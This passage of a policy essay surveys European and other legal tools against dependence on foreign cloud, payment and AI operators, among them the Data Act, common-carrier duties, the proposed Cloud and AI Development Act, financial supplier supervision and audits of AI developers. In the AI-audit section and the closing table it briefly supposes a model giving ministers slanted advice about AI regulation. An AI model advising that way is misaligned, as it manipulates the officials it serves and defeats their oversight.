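Providers can still charge a customer for ending a fixed-term contract early. The law firm RPC notes that this fee must be "proportionate", but that the Act gives no further guidance on what that means. For providers, the main drawback may be less predictable income, since customers who leave early may be entitled to refunds of what they have prepaid, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. Providers could recover some of the lost income by raising prices for everyone.

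It is too early to judge the Data Act's effect. Its ban on switching charges has not begun, and Germany adopted its implementing law only in March 2026 (Buza and Giardini, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). By then, the Commission had already proposed changes to the Act, which are set out in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025). The British finding that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch each year gives a baseline for later comparison. Britain has so far preferred voluntary commitments from cloud providers.

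The EU could go further under its Digital Markets Act, which imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that stand between businesses and their customers. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether two cloud providers should count as gatekeepers. By June 2026 it had designated no gatekeepers for cloud services, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

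### A duty to serve everyone

Rights to switch providers make a government less reliant on an operator's system. Common-carrier duties reduce the operator's discretion over that system by requiring the operator to publish its terms, apply them equally and refuse customers only for reasons the law accepts.

English judges long ago required ferrymen and innkeepers to serve the public, and the US Congress extended this duty to telegraph and telephone companies in 1910. Since 2016, EU rules have required internet access providers to treat all traffic equally, with some exceptions. A US appeals court struck down similar federal rules in January 2025. Cloud providers, card networks and AI developers remain largely free to choose their customers, within the limits of competition and discrimination law.

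If card networks had been common carriers in 2010, they could not have refused to process donations to WikiLeaks over a crime that no court had found. But the same duty might have forced Microsoft to keep storing Unit 8200's recordings until an authority ruled the surveillance unlawful. A common-carrier law therefore has to specify who decides whether a use is illegal, and how quickly, or it will protect harmful customers as well as unpopular ones.

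Extending the duty to social networks raises another difficulty, because a network that ranks posts does more than carry them. A 2021 Texas law treated the largest networks as common carriers and barred them from removing posts for the views expressed. The Supreme Court sent a challenge to the law back to a lower court in 2024, but indicated that a platform's choice of what to show is protected speech.

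The legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman wants platform regulation to go beyond equal treatment. In *Databite No. 105*, a Data & Society talk, he argues that Google, Facebook and Amazon are the core infrastructure of the modern economy and public sphere. He models his remedy on the public utility regulation that early twentieth-century reformers used to address private control of essential services, from railways to finance. A utility usually has to serve everyone, and a regulator also approves its prices and service quality.

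Rahman asks what about these firms is infrastructural. It could be the data they have accumulated, their position as gatekeepers, or their control of a function such as retail delivery or online speech. The answer determines how much a regulator has to oversee. A regulator could set terms for Amazon's marketplace without regulating its films, whereas treating the whole company as a utility would mean regulating both.

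Regulating a firm as a utility can entrench the monopoly it is meant to limit. Suppose the rules cost every licensed firm €50 million a year. An established firm with 100 million users pays 50 cents per user, while a newcomer with one million users pays €50. A regulator who also guarantees the established firm a fair return has a reason to keep out competitors that would take its most profitable customers. AT&T accepted regulation in return for its monopoly and kept it for about seven decades.

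Price regulation also has a political drawback. Once officials approve a firm's prices, the firm has more reason to lobby them, and they share the blame if it fails. A similar entanglement led the European Central Bank to defend the repo market.

Most of this objection concerns price control and protected territory. A duty only to treat customers equally guarantees no firm a profit, and it can help competitors who are also customers. So it seems sensible to start with equal treatment wherever a second network could plausibly appear, and to reserve full utility status for services where a single network will dominate anyway. The state would still depend on the operator, because a carrier forbidden to refuse service can still suffer an outage or receive an order from its home government.

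### Stopping a foreign owner at the door

The simplest protection against foreign command is to keep critical systems out of foreign ownership. The Dutch government blocked the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, a Dutch cloud provider. Solvinity supports DigiD, the login that Dutch residents use for government services, and the worry was that an American parent would bring DigiD's infrastructure within reach of American law. Biometric Update's *From data residency to tech sovereignty* reports that nobody had accused Kyndryl of misusing Dutch data.

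Switzerland, which is outside the EU, made a similar choice while its new national electronic identity system was still in preparation. Its justice minister, Beat Jans, stopped a plan to run infrastructure for the system on Amazon Web Services.

Both governments acted before they became dependent, so they had no records to move and no staff to retrain. Solvinity's owners lost a buyer, and Switzerland has to find or build another host. Blocking a purchase does not help a government whose records have been on an American cloud for ten years.

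Many armed forces seem to be in that position. The Future of Technology Institute, a Brussels think tank, studied how far defence systems in the EU and Britain rely on American cloud services. According to The Brussels Times, it put 23 of 28 countries at medium to high risk of a "kill switch" and considered 16 of them especially vulnerable, including Germany, Poland and Britain. It found only Austria fully sovereign.

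The count measures exposure, but not whether Washington would cut off an ally or how many weapons or units would stop working if it did. The same cloud can host a payroll system and a targeting system, and a military could go a week without payroll and not lose a war. The risk is still real, since Ukraine's drone units lost service in October 2026 while the United States was pressing their government over its choice of targets.

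The Data Act protects data already on a foreign provider's servers. It requires providers to take measures to stop foreign governments from accessing non-personal data in the EU where that access would break European law. If no international agreement covers a foreign order for data, the provider may comply only if that country's legal system requires such orders to be specific and proportionate and lets a court review objections. The provider can ask a national authority for an opinion and may refuse the order if it receives no reply within a month.

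An American judge does not have to accept that refusal. If the judge rejected it, the provider would face contradictory orders, as SWIFT did over Iran in 2018. The rule concerns access to data, so it also does not help a customer whose service a foreign government has ordered the provider to stop.

### Buying by sovereignty

Governments can also use their own spending to limit operators' power. The European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework scores providers on 48 criteria in eight areas, such as jurisdiction, operations and supply chain. In April 2026 the Commission used it to award contracts worth up to €180 million over six years. The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* lists the winners as StackIT of Germany, Scaleway of France, and groups led by Post Telecom of Luxembourg and Proximus of Belgium. The Dutch government has signed a framework agreement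 with StackIT. Denmark's state railway and Germany's public broadcasters have put similar requirements into their tenders.

These contracts are the clearest sign so far that concerns about sovereignty affect purchasing as well as political rhetoric. But the contracts are small. Those from the Commission are worth at most €30 million a year, while American providers invest about €10 billion in Europe every quarter.

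Earlier efforts made less progress. Gaia-X, a European project to link cloud providers, began in 2020. Its chief executive later acknowledged that there had never been a common definition of digital sovereignty, according to Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act*. Without one, a provider could call almost anything sovereign.

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would sort cloud services into four legally defined assurance levels. The Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) defines the levels in detail.

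| Level | Can a company from outside the EU control the provider? | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Yes | The provider has an establishment in the EU and keeps its equipment and customers' data there |
| **2** | Yes, if the provider shows that neither its owner nor a foreign government can read the data, disrupt the service or make it apply foreign sanctions | Staff and technical support are in the EU |
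| **3** | No, unless the Commission has approved an exception | Staff are EU citizens |
| **4** | No | No foreign company or government controls how the software develops |

Each member state would assess which public activities matter for public order, in areas such as energy, health, justice and defence, and choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each. Other public bodies would need level 1. If an assessment showed that a system was on an unsuitable cloud, the state would have up to 12 months to move it.

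The proposal is hardest to apply at Level 2, where a provider would have to prove that it could ignore sanctions like those behind the disconnection of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor. An American parent company can give its European subsidiary separate managers and encryption keys, but the parent remains subject to American law. Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the CLOUD Act made the stricter requirements "difficult to reach". The law firm William Fry, also writing on Mondaq, observes that a provider's level depends more on its corporate structure and home jurisdiction than on its engineering.

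Even level 4, the top level, allows some dependence on foreign suppliers, because the criteria cover software but not hardware. A provider could reach it with American-designed chips made in Taiwan. This is probably unavoidable for now, since no European firm could supply the chips. An export ban would also be less disruptive at first than an account suspension, which takes effect at once, because chips already in servers would keep working.

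A certificate does not reduce switching costs. Member states would have to consider using several providers, but could still choose just one. A ministry that moved everything from one American provider to one European provider would escape American orders but would still have to bargain with a single operator.

### Exceptions, costs and the state of the negotiations

A public body could ignore the levels if no adequate certified service existed, if a similar tender in the previous year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. Without these exceptions, the law might force a hospital to go without software it needs. But the exceptions will be easiest to invoke for specialised systems that few firms can supply, which tend to be the systems a government depends on most.

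The proposal would also give the country where a provider has its main establishment sole power to enforce the sovereignty rules against it. A lenient authority in one country could certify a service that the other 26 would then have to accept as sovereign. The two members of the European Parliament leading its work on the proposal have criticised such "label shopping", according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026).

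The European Parliament rapporteurs' draft report, published in November 2026, would set a common list of levels. techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* says that social security and tax records would go into level 3 and defence into level 4. A pensions ministry could then use an American provider only under an exception. The draft would also shorten the transition period to six months and extend the levels to critical activities of private firms in sectors such as energy and transport.

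The draft text from the member states' negotiations in the Council, by contrast, excludes defence and national security from the law entirely. Governments have traditionally kept such matters away from EU institutions, but the law would then not cover the military systems that worried the Future of Technology Institute.

No version of the proposal had become law by early December 2026. The Parliament had not adopted a final position, and after ministers met, Virkkunen welcomed "constructive progress" but announced no agreement, according to Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026). The target for adoption is late 2027. Under the Commission's text, risk assessments would come a year after the law took effect and migrations up to a year after that, so some ministries might not migrate until the end of 2029.

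Estimates of the cost come mainly from interested parties. In its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026), the European Commission expects the benefits to exceed the costs, most of which it calls one-off or transitional, but it gives no figure for either. techUK, which represents British technology companies, estimates that exclusion from contracts at levels 3 and 4 would cost the British economy between £19.55 billion and £22.34 billion over five years.

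techUK equates that sum with 41% to 47% of Britain's projected growth over the same period. This would mean that the economy was going to grow by only about £48 billion in five years. An economy of roughly £3 trillion gains that much in a single year at 1.6% growth, so the comparison seems to set five years of losses against one year of growth.

European customers would also face drawbacks. Raconteur warns that public bodies may end up with certified providers that cannot run demanding AI systems, and techUK raises the same concern about capacity. Both warnings are plausible because European providers are still small. Guaranteed public orders might help them grow, as the Commission hopes, but a ministry that switched early would have weaker service in the meantime.

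### What a national operator does for its own government

Moving a system home gives the domestic government power over it in place of a foreign one. The levels restrict only foreign governments. At levels 2 and 3, a provider must be able to disregard foreign sanctions unless they are lawful under European or national law, but no criterion protects a customer from an order by the provider's own government. Staff who handle classified information would need a security clearance from a member state, which gives that state some influence over who runs the system.

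A foreign operator can sometimes protect citizens from their own state, as Apple and Google arguably did with contact tracing in Europe. A national champion that depends on government contracts has more to lose by resisting its government. In Project SHAMROCK, American telegraph companies gave in to their own government.

The EU's Data Act lets public bodies demand data from private firms in cases of "exceptional need", but with fairly tight limits. Officials must justify each request and generally publish it, and they can ask for personal data only in a public emergency. Police and tax authorities cannot use the procedure, but they have other powers, which are easier to use when the operator's servers, staff and managers are all in the country.

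The best reply is that citizens can at least vote against their own government and take it to court. This reply is strong where courts are independent but weak where the government has captured them, and the proposed EU levels would work the same way in both cases.

An operator that collects less data avoids having to choose between two governments, because it cannot hand over records it never received. According to Biometric Update, the EU's planned identity wallet would let people disclose only what a transaction requires, much like the private proof of age that Lessig described in 2000. The pensions ministry, however, has to keep a central record of what people have earned.

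### Inspecting the suppliers of banks

Banks and ministries rent computers from the same few providers, but financial regulators have powers over those providers that other public bodies lack. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to check their technology suppliers and puts the most important suppliers under direct supervision. In November 2025 the European financial authorities named 19 such suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

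Supervisors can demand documents, inspect premises and impose daily penalties on a supplier that withholds information. When they find a weakness, they issue a recommendation, which the supplier may decline if it gives reasons. National regulators can then, as a last resort, make banks stop using the service. Regulators will hesitate to do this if they know the banks would need two years to move, which weakens the threat. The suppliers pay for the supervision through fees.

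Britain passed a similar law in 2023, and its detailed rules took effect in January 2025. They bind a supplier only after the Treasury has designated it as critical. The Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers when the fault at Amazon Web Services disrupted Lloyds Bank in October 2025.

Both regimes let inspectors compare several providers, which AT&T's regulators could not do. But the inspectors' job is to prevent outages and cyberattacks, and a provider can run a very reliable service while using its position to influence a minister. Their authority also covers only finance, so they could examine the cloud service behind a pensioner's bank account but not the one that produces the ministry's payment file.

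### Audits and pledges for AI developers

Developers of frontier models face a mixture of binding rules and promises, and the EU's rules are binding. According to Infostart, Virkkunen said that a developer may not continue to develop, sell or use a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable, and that the Commission would make full use of its enforcement powers. But the AI Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the Commission says the Act does not cover sovereignty.

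The US state of Illinois will require independent audits of AI developers from 2028. Because the law requires the audits, a developer cannot end them when it dislikes the findings. How much the auditors find will depend on who chooses and pays them, and whether they can look inside the models. In financial auditing, an accountant who wants to keep a client has a reason not to upset it, and AI auditors could face the same conflict. Models may also have changed a great deal by 2028.

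In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

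A company's promise to admit outside evaluators can still be useful. They may see models before release and hear what engineers worry about, which a statutory auditor who visits once a year may not. Companies can also start within weeks, while a legislature takes years. But the developer decides whether the evaluators stay for the next model. This could discourage them from reporting, for example, that a model gave ministers slanted advice about AI regulation, the subject the developer cares about most.

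Companies can abandon voluntary commitments more easily than legal duties. A developer in Illinois that refuses an audit in 2028 will be breaking the law, while a company that promised to host embedded evaluators and then sends them away will face bad publicity and perhaps questions from a few customers.

### Measures set against mechanisms

The Digital Markets Act also limits how firms use customers' data and set rules through design, but only if they are gatekeepers. A gatekeeper may not use its business customers' non-public data to compete with them, so Amazon's five-year promise to its sellers now has a counterpart in law. A gatekeeper must also give other developers access to the operating system functions that its own services use. An EU health ministry seeking access to Apple's Bluetooth functions would have a stronger case today than France had in 2020, unless Apple could show that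 the access endangered the system's integrity.

| Mechanism | Main measure | Legal force in December 2026 | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High switching costs** | EU Data Act | Binding, with the ban on charges from 12 January 2027 | Rewriting software and retraining staff |
| **Refusing or cutting off service** | Common-carrier duties | Binding for telephony and, in the EU, internet access | Cloud, card payments, satellites and AI models |
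| **Concessions to an operator that never has to threaten** | None | None | All of it, though a tested backup helps |
| **Reading or using customers' data** | Digital Markets Act | Binding on gatekeepers in the EU | What an operator learns from patterns of use |
| **Rules made through design** | Digital Markets Act | Binding on gatekeepers in the EU | Other operators' designs |
| **Vague contract terms passed down a chain of firms** | None aimed at it | None | Rules such as Mastercard's on its brand |
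| **Orders from a foreign government** | Blocked takeovers, Data Act, proposed Cloud and AI Development Act | First two binding, third still a proposal | Orders to stop a service, and foreign hardware |
| **Orders from the operator's own government** | None of these measures | Ordinary courts and elections only | Secret orders, and foreigners who cannot vote |
| **Suppliers that officials cannot check** | EU and British supervision of suppliers to finance | Binding, in Britain only after designation | Suppliers to ministries, courts and police |
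| **AI developers that outsiders cannot check** | EU AI Act, Illinois audits, company pledges, White House accord | AI Act binding, audits from 2028, the rest voluntary | Access that a developer cannot withdraw |
| **Slanted AI advice to officials** | None aimed at it | None | Single decisions, where nobody can compare results |
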